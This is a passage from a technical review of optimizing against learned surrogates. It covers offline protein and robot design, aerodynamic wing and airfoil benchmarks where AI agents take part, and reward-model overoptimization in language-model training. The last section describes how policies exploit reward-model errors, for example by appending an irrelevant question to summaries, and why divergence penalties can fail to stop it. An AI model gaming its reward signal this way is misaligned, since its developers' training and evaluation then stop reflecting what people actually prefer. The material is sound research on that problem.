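so the surrogate fits best where the search is now. Fannjiang and colleagues later used a similar ratio to correct conformal intervals.

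For example, suppose the true function is $x^2$, the data are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the surrogate is a straight line. An ordinary fit predicts 11 at $x=4$, where the true value is 16. If the search has moved towards larger $x$ and the program puts all the weight on the last two results, the line predicts 14. But this prediction depends on two results instead of four, so measurement noise would affect it more. Fannjiang and Listgarten track this reduction in usable data with the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. If ten of 100 results have a weight of 10 and the rest have 0.1, the effective sample size is about 12. They suggest not retraining when the effective sample size becomes too small.

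In their experiments, autofocusing usually improved the designs and otherwise did not make them worse. But in the seven-task comparison described below, adding it to CbAS slightly lowered the average score, from 0.699 to 0.687.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar designs

Conservative objective models, or COMs, need no generative model. During training, the program runs gradient ascent on the unfinished network from known designs, to find the designs that an optimizer would choose. It then trains the network to predict lower values for them. Let $D$ be the data and $\mu$ the designs found by gradient ascent. The loss is

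$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\big(\mathbb E_{\mu}[\hat f(x)]-\mathbb E_{D}[\hat f(x)]\big).$$

The first term is ordinary regression. The second lowers predictions at the designs found by gradient ascent. It also raises them at the known designs, so that the network doesn't predict low values everywhere. If gradient ascent no longer leaves the data, the average predictions for the two sets of designs are equal and the penalty is zero.

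In adversarial training for images, the network learns the correct label for each altered picture. With a fixed data set and no new tests, nobody knows the true value of a design that gradient ascent has found, so the program lowers the model's prediction for that design whether or not it was too high.

The loss also distorts predictions for known designs. If the network could adjust each prediction separately, it would minimize the loss by predicting $y+\alpha$ for a design with measured value $y$. A COM's output is therefore useful for guiding a search but is a biased forecast.

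Because $\alpha$ is difficult to choose without new tests, Trabucco and colleagues set a limit on how far the average prediction after gradient ascent may exceed the average over the data, and the program adjusts $\alpha$ to meet it. They used one limit for all continuous problems and another for all discrete ones. The final search starts from the best known design and takes 50 steps, the same number as in training, so that it stays where training has made the network's predictions conservative.

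They prove that, under smoothness and other assumptions, a large enough $\alpha$ makes the average prediction for the designs found by gradient ascent no higher than their average true value. The guarantee doesn't cover the single design with the highest prediction, so the optimizer's curse can still apply to it.

### How the methods compare

Design-Bench is a set of standard problems for comparing these methods. The table gives scores from the 2021 paper on COMs, which used an early version of Design-Bench with seven tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the score is the true value of the best one, averaged over eight trials. CMA-ES is the evolutionary search described earlier, run here on a learned surrogate.

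| Task | Source of the "true" score | Best in the data | Gradient ascent, one network | Gradient ascent, ensemble average | CbAS | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence that binds a protein | Measurements | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.927 | 0.953 |
| Fluorescent protein | Neural network | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.054 |
| DNA sequence for ribosome loading | Neural network | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.707 |
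| Superconductor | Random forest | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.503 | 0.465 |
| Body of the Ant robot | Simulation | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 | 0.876 | 1.214 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | Simulation | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.724 |
| Controller of a hopping robot | Simulation | 1.0 | 1.035 | 1.586 | 0.141 | 0.604 |
| Normalized average | | | 0.750 | 0.852 | 0.699 | 0.674 |

COMs had the highest normalized average, 0.985, and were the only method to beat the best known design on every task. Gradient ascent on an ensemble's average prediction came second, ahead of CbAS and other specialized methods. Gradient ascent on the ensemble's lowest prediction scored 0.829. Researchers later applied this form of pessimism to reward models.

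Individual results varied widely around the averages. On the Ant robot, gradient ascent on one network found nothing close to the best known design, while CbAS improved considerably on that design. CMA-ES did best on this task, but its result had a standard deviation of 0.73 across trials. On the hopping robot, CbAS failed badly, probably because 3,200 examples are too few to fit a generative model of the controller's 5,126 variables.

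The same research group developed both COMs and the benchmark, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Scoring only the best of 128 designs also hides failures. If only 1% of a method's proposals were good, a batch of 128 would still have a 72% chance of containing a good one. This scoring suits a laboratory that can test 128 candidates, but not an engineer who can build only one.

The learned evaluators are a more serious weakness. The 2022 version of Design-Bench has eight tasks and drops the two scored by neural networks, but it still scores superconductors and drug molecules with random forests. In *Design-Bench*, Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that these evaluators may be inaccurate. They consider this acceptable because it lets them include problems that would otherwise need physical experiments, and they note that the evaluators are trained on more data than the methods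 being tested.

The random forest that scores superconductor designs had a rank correlation of 0.92 with measurements on held-out materials, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on designs chosen by an optimizer. It also predicts by averaging measured values, so it can't predict a critical temperature above the highest in its training data, even for a material that would break the record. The results for robots and for DNA binding are stronger evidence, because a simulation or a measurement supplies the true score.

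Researchers have since proposed many other methods, including some that use diffusion models, which turn random noise into designs step by step. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) cites several of these methods and treats the problem as one of ranking designs. As in evolutionary search, a correct ranking would be enough, but here it must hold for designs that nobody has measured.

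### When the data cover the whole design space

A fixed data set is much less of a handicap when there are few variables. In *Inverse design of drying-induced assembly of multicomponent colloidal-particle films using surrogate models*, Kundu, Bush and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to make films with a chosen internal structure. Such films form when a liquid containing small and large particles dries, as in latex paint. The three variables were the particle size ratio, the drying rate and the initial amount of small particles.

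Kundu and colleagues simulated between 7 and 729 films, spread across the permitted range, and fitted kriging models and two kinds of polynomial as surrogates. The surrogates predicted the loss, which measures how much a film's composition differs from the target at each depth. For each of 100 targets, they minimized the predicted loss and then simulated the chosen film once to find its true loss. They considered a loss below 0.025 good and one below 0.05 acceptable for some targets.

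| Surrogate | Simulated films | Median true loss of the chosen films |
|---|---|---|
| Either polynomial, smallest version | 7 or 27 | About 0.1 |
| Sparse polynomial | 69 | 0.04 |
| Kriging | 69 | Below 0.05 |
| Dense polynomial | 729 | 0.02 |
| Kriging | 729 | Below 0.025 |

The surrogates tended to overestimate small losses, which made the best films look worse than they were. This is probably because the true loss falls to a sharp point at the target, which a smooth surrogate rounds off.

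The data also covered the whole region being searched. The largest data set was as dense as a grid with nine values per variable. The same density for the Ant robot's 60 variables would take $9^{60}$ simulations. Every target came from a film that Kundu and colleagues had already simulated, so a perfect match always existed, whereas a manufacturer's target might not be achievable. The simulation also simplifies how the liquid moves the particles.

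### What too much caution costs

When a design has many variables, the designer has to decide how far from the data to trust the surrogate. The best designs usually lie at the edge of what the data cover, or beyond it. If $\alpha$ is too large, a COM predicts higher scores for known designs than for any others, and the search stays where it started. CbAS can similarly reject an excellent protein because it is unlike any that researchers have measured.

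Suppose a surrogate predicts that performance improves by one unit for each unit of distance $d$ from the best known design. The true improvement is $d-0.1d^2$, which peaks at $d=5$. The designer subtracts a penalty of $c\,d^2$ from each prediction and picks the design with the highest result.

| Penalty weight $c$ | Distance of the chosen design | Predicted improvement before penalty | True improvement |
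|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A penalty that is too large can lose at most the available gain of 2.5, but one that is too small can do far more harm. A designer who will build one untested candidate therefore has good reason to err toward a larger penalty. But the data near the known design may not be enough to determine which penalty is right. A designer who can test a batch could include one candidate for each penalty and keep the best, which in this example would achieve the full gain of 2.5.

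## Predicted and verified performance in aerodynamic shape optimization, since 2020

Aerodynamic designers can usually simulate some candidates during a search, unlike designers who have only a fixed data set. But each simulation is slow, and the possible improvement can be smaller than the surrogate's error. *Deep Learning Techniques for High-Dimensional Surrogate-Based Aerodynamic Design* (Hariansyah and Shimoyama, 2022) describes a search over 193 variables to reduce the drag of a standard research wing for an airliner about the size of a Boeing 777. They expected no large gain because the wing was already good. If the best possible wing has 2% less drag, a surrogate with a 2% error can predict the same drag for an unimproved wing.

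The simulations use computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which solves the equations of air flow on a mesh of small cells. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) lists typical computing times. Its airfoil simulation is much faster than the others because it uses XFoil, a simplified program for airfoils (wing cross-sections).

| Shape | Variables | One surrogate prediction | One simulation |
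|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 18 | 0.001 processor-seconds | 0.5 processor-seconds |
| Swept wing near the speed of sound | 38 | 0.14 processor-seconds | 50 minutes on a graphics processor |
| Passenger car | 20 | 72 processor-seconds | 90 processor-hours |
| Delta wing | 2 | 0.1 seconds on a graphics processor | 450 processor-hours |

A wing with an excellent predicted score can perform worse than predicted in simulation. The simulation can also fail, leaving the difference between predicted and simulated performance unknown. A wing that performs well in simulation can still perform worse in a wind tunnel or in flight.

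### Filters for abnormal shapes

Designers often describe a wing's shape with control points that move its surface up or down. Moving these points independently produces many shapes that no engineer would build, such as airfoils with wavy surfaces. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write in *Efficient Aerodynamic Shape Optimization with Deep-learning-based Filtering* that simulating such shapes adds no meaningful information to a surrogate.

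Hariansyah and Shimoyama describe a "vicious circle" in which an inaccurate surrogate leads the search to an abnormal shape. The designer simulates that shape, adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate, which becomes less accurate, so the next search also ends at an abnormal shape. This is surprising, because adding the simulation result for a false optimum normally corrects the surrogate there. The surrogate may become less accurate because a neural network fits all its data with one set of weights, so fitting results for useless shapes can worsen its predictions for useful ones.

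Li and colleagues trained two networks to keep abnormal shapes out of the data. One generates realistic airfoils for the initial simulations. The other scores how normal an airfoil's outline is without a flow simulation, so the search can reject abnormal shapes quickly. Li and colleagues report that these methods can double the efficiency of the optimization.

Hariansyah and Shimoyama used the same kind of filter on the airliner wing. They trained a generator on 77 existing airfoils designed for flight near the speed of sound. They trained the filter on 4,000 generated airfoils, labelled 1, and 4,000 made by moving control points at random, labelled 0. The search considered 25,000 candidates at a time and required a filter score of at least 0.4. They report more accurate surrogates and lower drag than with a conventional surrogate search.

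The filter scores a shape only by how closely it resembles existing airfoils. It can therefore pass an ordinary-looking airfoil even if the surrogate greatly underestimates its drag, and it may reject a good airfoil for being unusual.

*On deep-learning-based geometric filtering in aerodynamic shape optimization* (2021) tested whether geometric filters exclude good designs. It covered 216 airfoil optimizations and several wing optimizations, for a conventional aircraft and a blended-wing-body, in which the wing and fuselage merge. Requiring a filter score of at least about 0.7 did not exclude the innovative shapes that maximized cruise efficiency.

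This is reassuring for cruise, but many existing airfoils were designed for efficient cruise, so a filter trained on them is most likely to accept the right shapes for it. Other tasks can need very different shapes. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) optimized a small glider to land in the shortest possible distance. During the search, the airfoil's thickness nearly doubled, to 21.7% of its front-to-back length, and it became more curved, so that the wing worked as an air brake. A filter trained on 77 airfoils for fast flight might have rejected this shape.

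### NeuralFoil's confidence output

Affinita and colleagues limited the search with a different measure, the surrogate's confidence in its predictions. Their surrogate was NeuralFoil, a network trained on XFoil results that runs about a thousand times as fast as XFoil. For a given airfoil and flight condition, it predicts lift, drag and turning moment, and returns a confidence between 0 and 1.

They optimized the airfoil and the glider's control movements together for each of three tasks: gliding as far as possible, landing in a short distance, and perching at a given point at almost zero speed. An inner optimization found the best flight path for every airfoil. One run would need about ten million evaluations of the aerodynamic forces, far too many to do each with a full simulation.

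The confidence also depends on the angle at which the wing meets the air and on the Reynolds number, which rises with speed and wing size. Requiring high confidence at every possible condition would exclude airfoils because of conditions the glider never meets. Affinita and colleagues therefore check only conditions near the current flight path. If $s_i$ are the points of a fixed grid of conditions and $s_t$ are the conditions along the path, airfoil $x$ must satisfy

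$$c(x,s_i)\ge 0.6\quad\text{whenever}\quad \min_t\lVert s_i-s_t\rVert\le 0.1 ,$$

where $c$ is the confidence and the distances are in scaled units. When a new airfoil changes the flight path, the program selects new grid points to check.

To test the constraint, they ran the short-landing search with and without it.

| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted landing cost (lower is better) | 160 | 192 |
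| Surrogate's mean confidence | Almost zero | 0.97 |
| Conditions near the flight path where XFoil failed | 92% | Not given |
| Median prediction error where XFoil worked | 13% | 3.5% |

Without the constraint, the predicted objective value was 17% lower, but the upper surface of the airfoil crossed the lower one. Nobody could build that shape, so the lower value was not a real improvement. Because XFoil failed at most of the conditions, Affinita and colleagues could not reliably measure how wrong the prediction was.

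Even with the constraint, the mean distance in the gliding task, recalculated with XFoil, rose from 24 to 60 metres. The next-best method, which first chose the airfoil for its lift-to-drag ratio and then optimized the flight, reached 41 metres.

The 3.5% error suggests that the optimizer did not exploit errors in the confidence estimate in the landing test. But XFoil also supplied NeuralFoil's training data, so the test can't reveal errors that the network learned from XFoil.

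### Verified airfoils and unverified cars

Fazliani and colleagues assembled 103 optimization tasks covering eight kinds of shape. Each task has a fast surrogate for the search, and most have a slower simulation for checking the result. Their airfoil tasks also use NeuralFoil.

In a search for the highest lift-to-drag ratio at one flight condition, NeuralFoil and XFoil differed by about 9% on the best design and by up to about 18% on others. NeuralFoil's average drag error is only 0.37% in normal flow and 2.0% after a stall, when the flow separates from the wing. Fazliani and colleagues say the errors were larger in this search because the best designs lay at the edge of the region where NeuralFoil's confidence is high, and because a ratio can magnify errors.

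In a task with several flight conditions, predicted and verified performance differed by at most 2.67% across the best designs from all the optimizers. When the score depends on several conditions, an airfoil gains less from an error at one of them. That may explain part of the improvement, but the study did not isolate the effect.

The car results were much worse. Every optimizer found a shape with very low predicted drag, but the cars were visibly unrealistic, with drooping rear ends. *ShapeBench* has no CFD simulation for cars, so the error in the predicted drag is unknown. Its diagnostic program runs fixed checks on the design, then gives the results and pictures of the shape to a language model, which writes a report. For the car, the report identified probable surrogate exploitation. Such a program can flag a strange shape, but establishing its drag requires a simulation or a physical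 test.

Fazliani and colleagues also compared optimizers, including some that use a language model to propose designs. The mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.013, so an optimizer's rank on one task was almost no help in predicting its rank on another. The searches run on surrogates, so an optimizer may also rank highly because it is better at finding surrogate errors. Simulating the final designs would show how much of its lead comes from better designs.

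### Choosing which shapes to simulate

A designer can also reduce surrogate errors by choosing better training shapes. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (Wei, Dufour and colleagues, 2026) compared four training sets for maximizing the lift-to-drag ratio of an airfoil at 0.85 times the speed of sound, with a thickness limit of 12%. The simulation ignored the air's viscosity.

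The loosely constrained set had 500 airfoils with 15 shape parameters, most of which varied between 0.1 and 2.5 times their starting values. The tightly constrained set had 500 airfoils with eight parameters, which could change by at most 30%. The historical set had 50 airfoils from a public database. For the fourth set, Wei and colleagues trained a diffusion model on those 50 airfoils and used it to generate 500 new ones, steering it towards shapes within the thickness limit.

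They trained a separate surrogate on each set, ran the same gradient search on each surrogate, and simulated the designs along the way. The last column shows how well the predictions matched the simulations over the whole search.

| Training set | Predicted lift-to-drag ratio of the final design | Simulated ratio | $R^2$ along the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely constrained | 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.33 |
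| Tightly constrained | 6.73 | 6.94 | 0.80 |
| Historical | 4.87 | 5.84 | 0.20 |
| Generated | 8.26 | 7.72 | 0.96 |

The surrogate with the highest $R^2$ was the only one that overestimated its final design, by 7%, but that design was also the best. The other three underestimated theirs, yet their searches went in worse directions. A designer who picked the surrogate with the smallest final error would have chosen the loosely constrained set and ended with a ratio of 6.62 instead of 7.72. The search on that set reached about 7.5 before falling back, so checking designs during the search and keeping the best would have closed most of the gap.

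The comparison doesn't show that the diffusion model alone caused the improvement, because the historical set was ten times smaller than the others and only the generated set accounted for the thickness limit during sampling. Each $R^2$ also comes from a different series of designs. The search on the generated set started from a ratio of about 0.6, and over such a wide range a surrogate can have a high $R^2$ and still be 7% wrong at the end of the search. Wei and colleagues present the results as a test of the workflow on a simplified problem, not as finished airfoil designs.

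They also tested whether a generator can go beyond its training shapes. They trained one on 75 compressor blades, all blends of six originals, and steered it towards a required twist. Of 300 new blades, 26% had invalid shapes because the steering had pushed the generator too far. Among the valid blades that came close to the required pressure ratio, the median efficiency was 90.7%, compared with 89.3% for the blends. This comparison is only indicative, because it includes just 45 generated blades and ten blends. These generated blades were not blends of the six originals, so training on a narrow set did not confine the generator to it.

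Steering a generator with a surrogate can create a new source of error. A diffusion model forms a shape gradually, so the surrogate has to score noisy, half-formed shapes although it was trained only on clean ones. In *Dflow-SUR*, Yang, Liem and colleagues (2025) avoid this by letting the generator finish each shape before the surrogate scores it. They then use the surrogate's gradient to adjust how the generator forms the next version. They report lower surrogate uncertainty than when the surrogate steers a shape as it forms.

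### Wings that the simulation cannot score

In *WingBench*, the aim is to find the wing, defined by 38 variables, with the highest lift-to-drag ratio at a required lift. The score is the geometric mean of the ratios at three speeds between Mach 0.785 and 0.853. The benchmark repeats the task at low, nominal and high levels of required lift. Optimizers run CFD during the search, and failed runs count against the budget like any others.

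Each search may use 4,096 surrogate predictions, which take about a second each, and 32 CFD evaluations, which average about 30 processor-hours. Each CFD evaluation returns either a score or the type of failure. At set points, the search must recommend one wing, which the benchmark simulates without returning the result. *WingBench* reports how many recommended wings get a valid score and the average of those scores.

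Of 6,629 evaluations, 4,009 returned no score. In 2,730 of these, the program rejected the wing as unsuitable for meshing or stopped before it had made a valid mesh. Most of the others failed in the flow solver, which ran out of time or stopped with an error. The surrogate had learned only from successful simulations, so it often predicted high scores for wings whose evaluations would fail.

These failures were repeatable. When the researchers reran 1,913 failed wings with the original meshing script from the surrogate's data set, only one succeeded. By contrast, the benchmark's settings worked for 999 of 1,000 wings that had meshed successfully in the original data. The searches had moved towards shapes that the existing tools could not mesh, though this doesn't prove that the wings are physically impossible.

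The benchmark compares five numerical optimizers, with ten runs of each at every load. Three are based on the evolutionary search CMA-ES:

- One completes its search on the surrogate, saves a list of 64 designs and simulates the 32 with the best predictions.
- Another makes the same kind of list but uses each CFD result to choose which saved design to simulate next.
- The feedback version runs one CFD evaluation after every eight surrogate generations. It uses the result to estimate which wings will fail and how wrong the surrogate is, and these estimates change the designs it proposes next.

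The fourth optimizer uses the same feedback with differential evolution, which creates designs by adding the scaled difference between two existing designs to a third. The last, SMAC3, is a Bayesian optimization program that uses CFD results but no pretrained surrogate. The table shows how many of the ten recommendations were valid after 32 CFD evaluations, followed by the mean lift-to-drag ratio of the valid ones.

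| Optimizer | Low load | Nominal load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, best predictions in order | 0 | 4; about 33.2 | 5; about 32.1 |
| CMA-ES, results choose from the list | 0 | 4; about 33.2 | 5; about 32.1 |
| CMA-ES, results change the proposals | 6; 16.8 | 10; 33.0 | 10; 31.6 |
| Differential evolution, results change the proposals | 10; 17.5 | 10; 31.1 | 10; 27.1 |
| SMAC3, no pretrained surrogate | 9; 10.6 | 7; 17.0 | 6; 12.8 |

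At nominal load, changing the proposals in response to CFD results raised the number of valid recommendations from four to ten with almost no loss of quality. The average of 33.2 for fixed-list searches excludes the six runs that produced no valid wing.

Choosing from each list more carefully didn't help because the search had filled it with wings that shared the same meshing problems and tended to fail together. In the searches that simulated the best predictions in order, 26% of the nominal-load evaluations returned a score. If each evaluation had an independent 26% chance of success, all 32 would fail in about one run in 15,000, but they all failed in six runs out of ten.

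Feedback needs more than a few CFD evaluations to show its full benefit. After four evaluations at nominal load, the feedback version of CMA-ES had a valid wing in all ten runs, but their average ratio was 28.7. The fixed-list searches already averaged about 33.2, although they had a valid wing in only three or four runs. A designer who could run only a few evaluations would therefore have to choose between a reliable result and a smaller chance of a better one.

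No optimizer was best at every load. At low load, differential evolution produced a valid wing every time. *WingBench* suggests this may be because it kept more varied designs, while CMA-ES searched too narrowly. The optimizers used surrogate predictions at different stages, so the experiment compares whole strategies and does not isolate the effect of modelling failures.

Classifiers trained on earlier failures did not reliably predict new ones. The researchers measured the probability that a classifier would correctly tell a random failed wing from a random successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. In cross-validation on the original data, this probability was between 0.65 and 0.71, depending on the load and the classifier. On wings proposed by the optimizers, which are the ones a designer would need to screen, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.75, so some classifiers did worse than guessing.

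### AI agents in the same search

*WingBench* also gave the task to AI agents. They all used the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and could study the original wing data, write and run code, fit their own predictive models, and use numerical optimizers to propose designs. One version of the agent worked without a set procedure. Another had to write a reflection after each CFD result. In the planning version, four independent planners each proposed two steps, and the agent took the first step of the plan with the highest estimated value.

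The table shows valid recommendations and mean lift-to-drag ratios after four CFD evaluations.

| Agent | Low load | Nominal load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| No set procedure | 9; 17.2 | 10; 31.1 | 10; 27.8 |
| Written reflection | 10; 17.3 | 10; 29.8 | 10; 26.8 |
| Planning | 10; 17.4 | 9; 29.3 | 9; 27.6 |

Neither reflection nor planning was consistently better than having no set procedure, although both needed extra calls to the language model. Each task was run ten times, so small differences mean little. Even if all ten runs produced valid wings, the true success rate could be about 70%.

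The agents used several safeguards that engineers have developed for surrogate searches. In one nominal-load run, the agent saw that the surrogate's predictions were too high and added a penalty for distance from the wings in the original data. The simulated ratio then rose from 33.15 to 33.40. After a meshing failure at low load, another agent avoided extreme sweep and added a check on mesh quality. Its next wing scored 16.04, but the following one scored only 15.74 despite a higher prediction.

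The agents' own predictive models were less reliable than the supplied surrogate. In one run, an agent's extra model overestimated performance by about 12%, while the supplied surrogate was within 0.5%. In another, an agent put off testing a type of wing partly because its own ensemble's predictions differed from the surrogate's. When it later tested a wing of that type, the score was 24.89, compared with predictions of 24.85 from the surrogate and 22.91 from the ensemble.

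The researchers then let the agents that had no set procedure continue to 32 CFD evaluations. All 30 runs found a valid wing. The best wings averaged 18.2 at low load, 33.0 at nominal load and 30.2 at high load. These averages were slightly better than differential evolution's at low load, level with those of the feedback version of CMA-ES at nominal load, and lower than that version's at high load.

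At high load, the success rate fell from 85% over the first four evaluations to 62.5% over the first 16, while the average best ratio rose from 27.8 to 29.8. This is consistent with a search that tries riskier wings while keeping the best verified one. An agent that avoided all failures might have missed some of those gains.

*WingBench* warns against using the scores to rank agents and optimizers. The four surrogate-assisted optimizers started with 62 CFD results that the agents did not have, while the agents could study the original wing data. The researchers did not match total computing, and they chose which agent to continue after seeing the early results. They also compared the agents' best verified wings with wings the optimizers recommended. The agents' last recommendation was their best verified wing in only 20 of 30 runs, although the experiment stopped asking for new recommendations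 after the fourth evaluation.

### From simulation to a real wing

Affinita and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and *WingBench* all checked their designs in simulation, so their results don't show how the designs would perform in a wind tunnel or in flight. The simulations also differ in how much physics they include. Wei and colleagues' calculation leaves out skin friction, so its lift-to-drag ratios would be too high for a real airfoil even if the surrogate matched the simulation perfectly. *WingBench* states that its repeat runs check meshing consistency and do not validate aerodynamic accuracy.

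Using CFD results to guide the search reduces the influence of surrogate errors, but the search can then exploit errors in the CFD. If the mesh is too coarse to capture some of the drag on certain wings, those wings will score well and the optimizer will propose more like them. *WingBench* rejects poor meshes, flow calculations that do not converge and ratios above 40. These checks can catch obvious faults but can miss errors that produce plausible scores.

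A physical test should include the original wing as well as the optimized one, because testing only the optimized wing would show that the simulation was wrong but not whether the optimization had reduced drag. Suppose the simulation gives drag values of 100 for the original wing and 95 for the optimized one, and the wind tunnel gives 104 and 99. The simulation is about 4% too low for both, but the improvement of 5 is real. If the tunnel gives 104 and 103 instead, most of the predicted improvement came from simulation error.

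## The same failure in learned reward models, since 2020

Developers of language models also optimize against a surrogate. People can compare tens of thousands of answers, but training requires a score for every answer the model tries. Developers therefore fit a network, called a reward model, to the human comparisons and use its scores in training. Human judgment is the high-fidelity evaluation, and the optimizer adjusts the language model, which researchers call the policy.

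### Training on human comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. Labelers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a reward model $r$ so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

$$P(\text{first preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} .$$

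A one-point lead in score over another summary means a 73% chance of being preferred. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

The method worked well when optimization was moderate. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

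Stiennon and colleagues then optimized several policies increasingly strongly against an earlier reward model and asked labelers to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, the reward model predicted further improvement while the labelers' ratings fell, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The most heavily optimized policy wrote long, poor summaries full of odd phrasing, though they still gave the gist of the post.

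Some of the reward models' errors were easy to find. For posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher with an irrelevant "What should I do?" added at the end, probably because posts in other forums often ask for advice. A policy could raise its score by adding that question to every summary.

The larger reward model agreed with labelers on 70% of comparisons between summaries from an imitation-trained policy, but on only 62% of comparisons between summaries from an optimized policy. Labelers also agreed with each other less often on the optimized policy's summaries, 60% of the time instead of 71%, so some of the decline may reflect harder choices.

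### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring this failure with human labelers is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models. As they optimized policies against the proxies, they measured the true score with the gold model.

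They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, without any further training. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the initial policy $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$K=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt K .$$

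A divergence of 4 means that the new policy's answers are typically about $e^4\approx 55$ times as likely as they were under the initial policy. For best-of-$n$ selection, $K=\log n-(n-1)/n$. The gold scores, measured from a starting value of zero, fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, with a gold score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The second peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with a gold score of $\beta d$.

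The table works through the first curve with made-up values, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, and a proxy score of $1.3d$.

| Answers compared | Divergence $K$ | Distance $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at about 147 answers, but the peak is not visible in the proxy score. The gain would fall to zero only at $d=4$, which takes about 24 million answers.

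Gao and colleagues trace the gap between the scores to the same two causes as in engineering. The first is the optimizer's curse. They derive the formula for the expected true value that Smith and Winkler's remedy uses, which implies that with independent normal errors the gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. The gold score fell, so there must be another cause. They mainly blame answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. In the last row of the table, the difference in initial slopes accounts for 0.95 of the 3.45-point gap, and the $\beta$ term for the other 2.5.

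Gao and colleagues chose the form of the first curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second curve can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and training on more comparisons generally helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy five times as large reached its peak at almost the same divergence.

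*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human ones.

### The divergence penalty and the trust region

Stiennon and colleagues did not train their policies on the reward model's score alone. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

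$$r(y)-c\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

The penalty keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, much as a trust region keeps a design near tested ones. It also stops the policy from producing nearly the same summary every time, a purpose trust regions don't have.

The penalty has a fixed centre and usually a fixed weight, and training includes no check against human judgment. A trust-region algorithm, by contrast, verifies each step and then moves and resizes the region. In the table above, going from 147 answers to 1,000 raises the proxy score by 0.56 and lowers the gold score by 0.05, so a trust-region algorithm would reject the step, but the penalized score would still rise for any weight $c$ below about 0.29. The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy, but it doesn't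 check those updates against human judgment either.

The penalty is closer to the methods for designing from a fixed data set. The policy that maximizes the penalized score is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/c}.$$

As in Brookes and colleagues' protein method, each candidate's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its predicted quality. Stiennon and colleagues used a weight of $c=0.05$ in several runs. At that weight, overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its probability relative to other answers by about 22,000.

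Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given divergence the gold score was no higher than without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping at the right point requires knowing where the gold score peaks, which you can't tell from the proxy score.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the initial policy.

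Suppose, for example, that the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than $x$ is $1/x^2$. One answer in a trillion is overrated by more than a million points. A policy that gives such answers one time in 1,000, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 1,000 points on average. Its divergence is only about $0.001\times\log(10^9)\approx 0.02$, because 99.9% of its behaviour is unchanged. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with the same divergence could raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{2\times0.02}=0.2$.

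Kwa and colleagues show that when the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can make the optimal policy arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so the theorem doesn't explain the declines Gao and colleagues observed. But it does show that a small divergence doesn't guarantee safety with other sources of reward.

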